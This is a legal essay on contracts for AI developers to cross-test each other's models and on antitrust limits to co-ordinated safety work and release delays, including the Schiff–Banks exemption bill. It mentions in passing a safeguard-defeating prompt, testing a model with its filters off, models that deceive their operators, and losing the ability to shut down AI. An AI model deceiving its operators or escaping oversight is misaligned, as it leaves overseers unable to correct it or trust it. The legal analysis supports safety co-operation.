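The trial judge had at first thought the lost profits too speculative and had awarded PharmAthene a share of SIGA's future profits instead. When the Supreme Court sent the case back, the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded in 2014 that PharmAthene had proved its claim to a lump sum. PharmAthene's expert had forecast ten years of sales, deducted costs and the payments due to SIGA, and discounted the result to its value in December 2006. His total was $1.07 billion. The judge tested his assumptions in turn:

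| Assumption | PharmAthene's expert | The judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the drug succeeds | 84% | Accepted |
| Price per course of treatment | $100 | Accepted |
| First sales | 2008 | 2010 |
| Sales to the national stockpile | About 14.8 million courses over four years | Accepted, but over five years |
| Military patients who cannot use the vaccine | 10% | 5%, which halved military sales |
| Foreign sales | Equal to sales to the stockpile | None proved |
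| Repeat orders as the drug expires | Every four years | None proved |

The revised calculation came to $113 million, less than 11% of the expert's figure. PharmAthene had to prove that it would have made some profit, but could then estimate the amount. The judge also resolved doubts against SIGA where its own breach had created them, for instance about what development would have cost under a licence. SIGA could not easily call the drug's prospects speculative, because it had valued ST-246 internally at $3 billion to $5.6 billion before the breach. The Supreme Court upheld the award in 2015. Justice Valihura dissented on this point, arguing that lost profits under an unsigned contract are usually too uncertain, so courts tend to award only wasted costs.

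Interest brought the award to about $195 million by January 2015, according to SIGA, which was in bankruptcy proceedings by then. PharmAthene reported that the reorganisation plan let SIGA pay in cash or hand over all its shares. SIGA chose cash and made the final payment in November 2016, almost ten years after the breach. PharmAthene (2016) put the total at about $217 million.

A developer that signed a Type II agreement governed by Delaware law would have good reason to take its duty to negotiate seriously, but if it refused in bad faith to complete the agreement, the other developer might prove the breach and still recover little. The judge in this case could base damages on prices the parties had agreed, a sales forecast both had used, and the defendant's own emails about what it thought the drug was worth. A term sheet for cross-testing would list models and dates, and the results have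 no market price, so a court would have less evidence for estimating the loss.

### Implied duties and promises of effort

Courts can read some duty to co-operate into a binding contract. In *Mackay v Dick* (1881), a Scottish case in the House of Lords, a railway contractor had bought a digging machine on condition that it passed a test at a properly prepared rock face. He never provided such a face and refused to pay because the machine had not passed, but the House of Lords held that he had to pay. Lord Blackburn explained that when a contract requires something that both parties must help to bring about, each promises to do its part, even if the contract does not say so.

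The UNIDROIT Principles, model contract rules drawn up by an intergovernmental institute in Rome, contain a similar duty. Under article 5.1.3, each party must co-operate with the other when the other may reasonably expect help in performing its own obligations. The Principles apply mainly when parties or arbitrators choose them.

These duties help carry out an existing agreement. If Developer A has promised to test Developer B's model by 1 June, B must open an account for A's testers and answer their questions about how to run the model. If the contract does not mention testing, neither rule creates a duty to test. American courts also imply a duty of good faith in performing contracts, and English judges do so in some long-term relationships, but they rarely use it to add a substantial obligation that the parties left out.

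Parties who want more can promise "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts" (English lawyers usually write "endeavours"). These promises govern a company's conduct rather than the result, and disputes tend to be about how far it must act against its own interests. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (2012), the airport had promised to co-operate with a budget airline and to use its best endeavours to promote the airline's low-cost services. It later refused to handle flights outside normal opening hours because it lost money on them. By two to one, the Court of Appeal held that the airport had broken its promise, since early and late flights were essential to the airline's business. In *Bloor v Falstaff* (1979), a brewer had promised its best efforts to sell a brand of beer, then cut back the marketing to protect its profits. An American appeals court held that the brewer had broken its promise,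 because it had to do more for the brand than suited it, though not so much that it would ruin itself.

English lawyers generally regard "best endeavours" as more demanding than "reasonable endeavours". Delaware judges have seen much less difference between such phrases, and have read several of them as requiring all reasonable steps. Developers are safer naming some of the steps in the contract. A promise to use "best efforts to assist in an incident, including two engineers within 24 hours" gives a judge a minimum to enforce even if the rest of the sentence is open to argument.

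Both cases concerned efforts to sell something, and judges could compare the defendant's conduct with ordinary business practice. Cross-testing has few established practices so far, so an arbitrator deciding whether a developer had made "reasonable efforts" to look for signs of deception in a rival's model would have little to go by except the two companies' own habits.

### Confidentiality and exit

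Cross-testing can expose both developers' secrets, since the one whose model is tested may learn how its rival designs tests. Some useful information also belongs to third parties, such as customers whose conversations appear in a model's logs, or a software vendor that has not yet fixed a flaw. A developer that agreed to hand over everything might have to break a promise to one of them.

Contracts that require companies to share information usually make an exception for confidential information, but almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so a broad exception would cancel the duty to share. A narrower arrangement would let only named safety staff see the material and forbid them to use it for product development. If a developer still wanted to hold something back, it would send the item to a neutral expert, who would decide whether to pass on all, part or none of it.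 The contract should also leave both developers free to report dangers to public authorities, because their duties to each other could otherwise interfere with their duties to those authorities.

Breaches of confidence would be hard to detect. A tester who mentions a rival's training method to a colleague over lunch leaves no record. This risk is perhaps the best commercial reason for a developer to refuse cross-testing, and a contract would only partly reduce it.

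A contract is harder to leave than a voluntary pledge. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause by amending its own policy, whereas a company that stops performing a contract without a right to end it is in breach. But few companies would sign a contract they could never leave, and if it sets no duration, English and American courts will often let either party end it on reasonable notice. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could then give notice before the tests began. The parties can prevent this by setting a notice period longer than the gap between major models and by providing that any duty already triggered continues after a party leaves. If a developer gives six months' notice in January and plans a release in April, it must still submit the April model to testing.

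### Why the usual remedies fit badly

Suppose Developer A finds a prompt that defeats safeguards across the industry and, in breach of contract, does not tell Developer B. A criminal uses the prompt on B's model, and B has to pay its customers $40 million. To recover that money from A, B must prove that A had made the discovery, that B would have fixed its model in time, and that the fix would have stopped the criminal. A will answer that B ignored other warnings, or that the criminal would have found another way in.

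English law partly solves B's problem. Under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), B must show that it would probably have made the repair. If the outcome then depended on someone else, here the criminal, a court can award damages in proportion to the lost chance. If the judge put the chance of stopping him at 25%, B would recover $10 million. American courts are less consistent about awarding such damages. If no incident follows, B has very little measurable loss, even though the silence put the public at risk.

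A party can instead ask a court to order performance, but courts hesitate to do so when the parties would have to work together over a long period. In *Co-operative Insurance Society v Argyll Stores* (1997), the operator of the Safeway supermarkets had promised to keep a shop in Sheffield open for the length of its 35-year lease. The shop was losing money, so the operator closed it in 1995, with almost two decades of the lease left. The House of Lords refused to order it to reopen. Lord Hoffmann explained that the landlord might have to return to court repeatedly to argue over whether the tenant was running the shop properly, with the tenant under threat of punishment for contempt. He also thought it wasteful to keep two hostile parties in a relationship that a payment of damages could end.

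The trial judge in the SIGA case had the same worry. Seitz notes that the judge refused to order the companies to resume negotiating because supervising them would have been too great a burden. An order to two rival laboratories to "co-operate" would be even harder to supervise, since the judge would also have to understand the tests.

Lord Hoffmann, however, distinguished orders to carry on an activity from orders to achieve a result. A judge can look at a finished result once and decide whether it complies. So a court would more readily order a developer to deliver an existing test report by Friday than to take part in joint testing for a year. A court can also forbid a tester from using confidential material, because it has nothing to supervise unless someone complains.

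### What the parties can settle in advance

If a contract sets agreed damages for each breach, the injured party has to prove only the breach, not the loss it caused. Courts will not enforce a sum that is merely a punishment, but the English test is generous. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had suffered no direct loss, because the charge protected a legitimate interest and was not out of all proportion to it. An interest in not releasing dangerous models without a second opinion should also qualify as legitimate. American courts usually ask whether the sum was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, and allow more leeway where loss is hard to prove. This makes it difficult to choose a figure. An American judge may see a sum large enough to influence a company with billions in revenue as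 a penalty, but if the sum is smaller, the company may choose to pay it and withhold the information.

Developers can make damages easier to collect by each depositing money with a neutral escrow agent, who pays it out on proof of a breach. A sufficient deposit would have spared PharmAthene the wait for SIGA's bankruptcy to run its course. The developers should pay in when they sign. In *King Crude Carriers v Ridgebury* (2025), ship buyers had promised deposits but failed to supply the documents needed to open the escrow accounts. Relying on *Mackay v Dick*, the sellers asked the UK Supreme Court to treat the accounts as if they had been opened, but it declined. The sellers could claim damages for the failure if they proved their loss, but could not claim the deposits as a debt.

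Expert determination suits technical disputes. The parties name a specialist in advance and agree to accept that person's decision. An engineer could establish in a day whether a developer had switched off a model's filters, which might take a court a year. English courts will seldom reopen such a decision unless the expert answered the wrong question or acted dishonestly. A losing party can still refuse to comply, and the winner must then sue on the contract or draw on the escrow.

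Many arbitration institutions can appoint an emergency arbitrator to make urgent orders before the main panel exists. The 2021 rules of the International Chamber of Commerce give the emergency arbitrator 15 days from receiving the file to make an order. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, so such an order would have come too late to stop it, but early enough to make a company preserve its logs or let investigators in. The Singapore International Arbitration Centre's 2025 rules also provide for a preliminary protective order within 24 hours of the arbitrator's appointment. Since August 2025, English courts have had express power to enforce an emergency arbitrator's orders, but courts elsewhere vary. A company can use these procedures only once it knows it needs help.

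### One clause, written in two ways

A short clause on cross-testing might read: "The parties shall co-operate on safety testing." A detailed one, with invented figures, might read:

> At least 30 days before it releases a covered model, a party shall give the other party's test team access to the model for ten working days, with the filters listed in Schedule 1 switched off. Within five working days after access ends, the test team shall deliver a report on every test in Schedule 2. If the parties disagree about whether access or a report meets this clause, the expert named in Schedule 3 shall decide within three working days, and the decision binds both. A party that misses a deadline shall pay the other $5 million for each week of delay, up to $40 million, from the sum it placed in escrow on signing.

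The agreement would define a "covered model" elsewhere, for example by the computing power used to train it. Six disputes are easy to foresee:

| Dispute | Short clause | Detailed clause |
|---|---|---|
| A developer refuses all testing | Probably a breach, but the other must prove its loss | A breach; the agent pays $5 million a week |
| It offers access only after release | Unclear | A breach |
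| It leaves its filters on | Unclear | The expert compares the access with Schedule 1 |
| The report omits a test | Unclear | The expert compares the report with Schedule 2 |
| The testers worked carelessly | Unclear | Still unclear |
| The results are alarming and the developer releases anyway | Probably no breach | No breach |

Lawyers might still prefer the short clause for some purposes, because it covers dangers that nobody foresaw and would give a judge some basis for acting against a company that refused even to answer emails. But most developers would co-operate a little, and the clause does not define how much co-operation is enough.

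The detailed clause turns most of the duty into obligations of result. Careful testing has to remain an obligation of conduct, but the parties could improve it by requiring testers to take at least as much care as they do with their own company's models. The parties would also need to keep Schedule 2 up to date. If they only promised to agree on new tests each year, the problem in *Walford* would arise again. They can avoid it with a fallback rule that the expert chooses the tests if they have not agreed by 1 March.

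The timetable may also leave little time to repair a serious fault, since the report may arrive only nine days before release if access starts exactly 30 days before it. A developer that refuses access outright loses its $40 million after eight weeks, and further delay then costs it nothing under this clause. The parties could also let the expert order access, or let the other developer suspend its own performance, though suspension would mean less testing.

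Neither version obliges a developer to act on what it learns. The parties could add a duty to delay release until the expert was satisfied. This would do much more for safety than exchanging reports, but it would also attract far more attention from competition authorities, because two rivals would be agreeing when to release products.

### Outsiders, the public and the power to waive

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a developer that thinks testing will slow it down can stay out. The signatories could offer it incentives to join, such as warnings about new attacks, but they cannot compel it.

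People outside the contract usually cannot sue on it either. In England, however, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit that person and the parties did not intend otherwise. American courts similarly let an intended beneficiary sue, but not someone who would merely have gained from performance. Two developers could therefore give a platform such as Hugging Face an enforceable right to warnings. They have little reason to give the general public the same right, since each would be exposed to claims from millions of people. Company lawyers also routinely add a sentence excluding third-party rights.

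The signatories also control whether the contract is enforced. If both are hurrying to release new models, both may prefer to skip the tests, and they can agree to waive them for that round or cancel the contract. Neither then has a complaint, and ordinarily nobody else has standing to object. A state that wanted the tests to continue would need its own power to require them, and international judges advised in 2011 that states cannot meet their duty to regulate deep-sea mining companies through contracts alone. A named beneficiary is in a stronger position than the public. Under the 1999 Act, once the beneficiary has told the developers that it accepts the promise, or they know it has relied on the promise, they generally need its consent to remove its right, unless the contract lets them do so without it.

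## Competition law as a limit on co-operation

Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing on what each will sell and when, and a promise to delay a release until a rival's tests are done comes close to such an agreement. American developers have for years cited competition law as a reason they don't co-operate more, while several officials reply that it already leaves room for genuine safety work. Both sides are partly right, because the legal risk depends heavily on what the developers agree to do.

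### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. The section also requires an agreement, so a developer that independently decides to delay a model does not break it, even if other developers independently make the same decision.

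Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, that is, regardless of whether they did harm or had a good purpose. These include price-fixing, dividing up customers and, usually, restricting output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm, for example that the agreement kept a better product off the market. The defendants can then point to a benefit, such as a product that neither could have made alone, and the plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. These cases are slow and expensive, though defendants win most of them.

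The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can sue, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. A private plaintiff that wins receives three times its loss. If a jury found that an agreed delay had cost subscribers $100 million, the developers would owe $300 million plus legal fees, and the plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one developer.

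### Four kinds of co-operation

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that cross-testing, incident reports and jointly built models are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that most would probably survive the rule of reason. Agreements to pause development worry him more. The risk rises as an agreement takes more commercial decisions out of each developer's hands:

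| What the developers agree to do | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share threat data, such as a prompt that defeats safeguards | Low risk under the rule of reason | Including prices or customers' details |
| Share test methods and results | Low to moderate risk under the rule of reason | Results that reveal a rival's launch plans |
| Adopt a common threshold that models must meet before release | Moderate to high risk, probably under the rule of reason if it works as a technical standard | A threshold that shuts out a competitor or discourages members from exceeding it |
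| Delay training or release together | High risk, possibly illegal per se | No specific danger and no end date |

Sharing test results can reveal information about a developer's future products to its competitors, whereas sharing a prompt that defeats safeguards reveals almost nothing about them. If Developer A learns in March that the model Developer B will release in April is poor at writing software, A can delay its own launch or keep its prices high. Restricting the results to named safety staff therefore lowers the antitrust risk and protects B's secrets.

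### Why a safety motive is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), a professional society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that under the rule of reason a defendant cannot argue that competition itself is unreasonable. Justice Stevens pointed out that many products can cause serious harm, and wrote that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

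The U.S. Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* is awkward for AI developers. Askell and colleagues argued for co-operation because competition pushes companies to cut corners, which is close to the argument the engineers lost. An expert on the panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested that the decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all.

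Preventing a catastrophe does not count as a benefit to competition, even if it is the developers' real reason for an agreement, so they have to describe its benefits in terms of competition. A shared test that shows customers how well each model resists attack gives buyers better information, and a joint set of tests may cost less than separate ones. A good lawyer can usually find a competitive benefit in shared tests, but would struggle to find one in an agreement to wait.

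### Standards that exclude rivals

*Allied Tube v Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a set of safety rules that a private association publishes and many US state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and wanted the code to approve it. Allied Tube and other steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, before the tripling that US antitrust law requires.

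Allied Tube argued that it had in effect been lobbying for legislation, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed because companies with a financial interest had used their votes in a private body. It held them liable for the harm that the standard caused in the market independently of any law that adopted it.

The planned standards body for frontier AI would run a similar risk if its founders wrote a test that no open model could pass and large customers began to insist on the body's approval. The founders could lower the risk by giving outsiders votes, publishing the technical evidence for each rule and letting rejected developers appeal. They would run much less risk if they jointly asked Congress to impose the same test, because the law protects genuine lobbying even when rivals do it together.

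### Agreements to slow development

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme of co-ordinated pausing. When tests reveal a dangerous capability in one developer's model, the other developers also stop work on similar models until someone has investigated. Felstead assesses their four versions:

- If each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, there is little risk, because nobody has agreed to anything.
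- If the developers sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable, because courts ordinarily condemn agreements to restrict output per se.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and promises to pause whenever the auditor reports that another's model has failed, the risk remains. One company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The auditor's independence would give them some argument for the rule of reason.
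- If a law requires the pause, the developers do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

The law is unsettled on competitors that contract separately with the same intermediary. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that allegedly gave non-public prices and occupancy data to the same software supplier. In July 2026 a federal appeals court found it plausible that the hotels had reached an illegal agreement by doing so. A year earlier, the federal appeals court that covers California had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit about Las Vegas.

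Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported his proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down by itself and object only to an agreement to do so. They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

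The plaintiffs will have to prove that Amodei's proposal and the other three executives' public support for it amounted to an agreement between their companies. They will also have to show that they suffered a loss. Another federal judge recently rejected consumers' claim that Google's contracts had held back innovation in search, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers may find it just as hard to prove that a better model would have reached them sooner.

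A signed agreement with dates would expose the companies to much greater legal risk. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a co-ordinated slowdown as a restriction on output. Courts also refuse to enforce illegal agreements, so a developer that kept to such an agreement could not sue a rival that broke it.

### Article 101 of the EU treaty

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between member states. A single meeting at which competitors reveal their plans can be enough to establish a concerted practice. Prohibited agreements are void, and the European Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

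Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies must assess for themselves whether they qualify, and must prove it if anyone challenges them. The test leaves more room for safety arguments than American law does. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement by most of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It counted the benefit to the environment as well as the savings on electricity bills. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, such wider benefits can count if the people who receive them largely overlap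 with the product's buyers. Developers could argue that their customers are as exposed to an AI-designed pathogen as everyone else.

To show that a common release threshold was indispensable, developers would also have to explain why each could not adopt it alone. The 2023 guidelines accept that the first company to adopt a costly standard may lose business to the others, so the reasoning of Askell and colleagues has some legal support in Europe. An agreement to stop all frontier training would be far harder to defend, because it might eliminate competition.

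Technical co-operation can also weaken safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over meetings at which they and Daimler had discussed how to clean diesel exhaust. All three had the technology to clean it better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers that agreed on a minimum safety standard would need to leave each other free to exceed it.

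### The argument for an exemption

The fullest case for a statutory exemption is Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in Just Security. They had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the present bill, so they write as advocates. Their argument rests on four premises.

Some argue that competition law is unclear about co-operation between AI developers. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. Lawyers have to analyse each proposal on its own facts, which takes time that engineers dealing with an attack may not have.

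Officials of both parties think the law is clear enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division until 2024, says legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". An article by lawyers on Mondaq quotes him alongside Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, who argued that existing law already covers dangerous products and that there is "no AI exemption" from it. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

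The officials are probably right about warnings of attacks, so an exemption for those would mostly confirm existing law. Agreements to delay releases are different, because the law seems more unfavourable to them than unclear about them. The Just Security essay concedes that a co-ordinated limit on releases might be illegal per se, and that public-safety arguments fare badly even under the rule of reason. An exemption for delays would therefore change the law substantially.

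The second premise is that company lawyers respond to the uncertainty by forbidding contact. The best public evidence for this is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation. This is the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, which Chinese developers have allegedly used to copy American models. Meserole said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

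Other evidence suggests that competition law is less of an obstacle. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) recounts an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against such copying. In September OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the same three companies had been working on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Two days later Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, said any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Companies that had found the law a serious obstacle could have done more to test it, although lawyers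 may well block calls between engineers while executives speak freely.

The third premise is that useful work is lost. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to four to six months. The companies hold different clues, such as suspicious accounts and patterns of use, and could detect copying sooner if they combined them. Schnabel and Crane also imagine several developers that would each give the government 90 days to test a model if the others did the same, but none wants to go first and lose two months to its rivals.

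Both examples are plausible, but neither shows how much of the loss antitrust law causes. The essay acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also discourage co-operation. An exemption would not have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their evidence sooner in July, because neither saw a link. Kanter also rejects the idea that companies must co-ordinate to make safe products. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption made "all of my alarm bells go off". A company's bad motive would be a reason to draft an exemption narrowly, but it doesn't show that the co-operation would be useless.

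The last premise, that agency guidance cannot stop private suits, is correct as a matter of law. The agencies can promise only how they will use their own powers, although a court may find their views persuasive. The subscribers sued within a week of Amodei's essay, and the FTC could not have prevented it. Guidance also depends on who is in office. The antitrust division's head left in February 2026 and was followed by an acting head and then Woodward, while a nominee for the permanent post awaited confirmation.

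Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November still preferred guidance to an exemption. One noted that industries have a long history of restricting competition in the name of safety. Others feared that a rule written by Congress would soon become obsolete as technology changed, whereas agencies can amend guidance more easily.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

In July 2026 a Democratic and a Republican senator, Schiff and Banks, in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, proposed the exemption that the essay defends. It is S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. It covers six risks:

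1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure or makes its operators lose control of it.
4. Developers, users or authorities lose much of their ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system.
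5. AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
6. AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four states.

The fourth item would probably cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The bill protects any organisation outside the federal government, so platforms would benefit as well as frontier developers. It also protects "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a rival could lend engineers to a victim. But a prompt that made models help with ordinary fraud would fall outside the list unless it also created one of the six risks.

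Section 3 allows companies to exchange information or assistance about a covered risk in good faith. It also allows them to agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI, provided they first send the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the proposed restriction. They do not need approval or have to wait before acting, and the bill does not limit how long a delay can last. The notice is exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn that an agreement existed.

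In both cases the companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, which the bill defines as allowing other purposes no more than an insubstantial part. Businesses would find this test hard to meet. Suppose three developers postpone their models because of a real danger, but one of them is also six months behind and welcomes the extra time. A plaintiff would use that company's internal emails much as PharmAthene used SIGA's.

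The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that relies on it must show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for the permitted purpose. A company that receives information must also use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. These requirements discourage abuse, but they make the bill less effective against private suits. Plaintiffs could still sue, and a judge often could not determine the companies' purpose until they had handed over documents and answered questions under oath.

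The bill's clause on sharing also does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. These exclusions do not apply to the clause on delays, so a plaintiff who suspected that a delay was a disguised boycott would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test.

Under section 4, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against companies that fail to prove their defence. The Attorney General can also stop companies that acted in good faith, by showing that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. A delay might increase those risks if it kept a defensive security tool from hospitals while attackers used a foreign model. The exemption would protect an agreement that badly harmed competition if the agreement did not increase those risks and the companies proved their purpose.

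### Three earlier models

Congress and the agencies have dealt with similar worries before. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Companies remained hesitant, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, from which the Schiff–Banks bill borrows much of its wording. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984 and was extended in 1993 and 2004, instead leaves joint research subject to antitrust law but guarantees the more lenient test.

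| Measure | What it covers | Protection from private suits | Agreed delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement | Technical data on cyber threats | None, beyond its persuasive value | Not covered |
| 2015 statute | Sharing data on cyber threats and defences, and helping to deal with attacks | The conduct is not a violation | Not covered |
| Research and production statute | Contracts for joint research and testing, and the work of standards bodies | The rule of reason applies, and participants that notify the agencies can limit damages to the actual loss | Not covered |
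| Schiff–Banks bill | Sharing and assistance on six AI risks | A defence that the companies must prove | Covered after notice |

Developers could already use the research and production statute for much of the testing they might agree to by contract. Felstead thinks it would cover joint work on test methods. But it protects companies only when they are making or performing a contract, so a hurried call between engineers at two companies would not qualify. It also excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or supply their products. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. The statute can also protect a standards body, but that protection does not extend to the companies taking part in it.

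The 2015 statute covers some AI incidents too, since a stolen credential or an attacking server is the same kind of evidence whether a person or an AI agent is using it. But it does not cover a test result showing that a model deceives its operators. Its protections have also been unreliable, lapsing for about six weeks in 2025 after Congress failed to renew it on time.

### Where the proposals stand

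By late November 2026 the Schiff–Banks bill had not become law. Senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The two chambers had yet to settle that bill's final text in late November (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), and public debate by then centred on chip exports. If the final text omits the exemption, time is short, because all unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Schiff will be in the majority, but he and Banks would have to reintroduce their bill.

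The agencies are working on a replacement for the general guidelines of 2000, which Ferguson had voted against withdrawing. In March, the acting head of the antitrust division promised clearer advice on collaborations (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Woodward said in September that the administration was also considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI. Neither document appears to have been published by early December.

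A developer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. The process often takes months, which is too slow for an attack in progress but quick enough for a programme of cross-testing. The companies seem to want more than these letters. Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that they had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a co-ordinated slowdown.

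### Permission, obligation and compulsion

None of these measures would oblige a developer to co-operate. An exemption is a safe harbour, a legal rule under which specified conduct does not count as a violation. Even if Congress passed the Schiff–Banks bill, a developer that found a flaw in every rival's safeguards could lawfully keep it secret. The 2015 statute expressly creates no duty to share and no liability for declining to take part. An exemption removes one reason not to share information, but the costs that Askell and colleagues described remain.

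A statutory duty would also solve much of the antitrust problem. If Congress required each frontier developer to send the others a description of certain flaws within 48 hours, a developer that complied would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with its rivals. Felstead treats it as obvious that a legally required pause breaks no antitrust rule, but cites no authority. He is right about conduct that a federal statute requires, though courts protect little beyond that unless Congress says so.

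In *Silver v New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms, without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. It defended the order by citing its statutory duty to regulate its members. The Supreme Court held that the securities laws displaced antitrust law only as far as necessary to make them work, and that they did not require the exchange to act without a hearing. But in *Credit Suisse v Billing* (2007), the Court barred an antitrust suit over how banks had jointly sold new shares, because the SEC closely supervised those sales and a jury might have punished conduct that the SEC allowed.

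A vague duty would give developers little protection against antitrust claims. If a statute told them only to "co-operate on safe release", and they chose a common release date, a plaintiff could argue that the date was their own choice. A statute that specified what information to share, with whom and by when would leave less room for that argument. Congress could also add an express antitrust exemption for acts that carry out the duty.

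Competition law still applies to an agreement that officials encouraged but did not compel. In *United States v Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus petrol to support its price, and argued that federal officials knew and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had provided a specific procedure for approval and they had not used it. By the same reasoning, companies that agreed on a delay at one of the meetings planned under the White House Accord could not rely on the president's signature as a defence.

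State legislatures have to do more than Congress to exempt co-operation from antitrust law. A state law can order each developer to file a report, and the developers that obey have made no agreement. But if the state lets developers set the rules themselves, it must clearly intend to displace competition and must actively supervise the result. California failed that test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v Midcal Aluminum* (1980) because it enforced wine prices that producers had chosen without reviewing whether they were reasonable. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied the supervision requirement to a North Carolina board of practising dentists that had driven cheaper competitors out of teeth-whitening. A state AI board made up of developers would need a public official with the power to veto or change its decisions.

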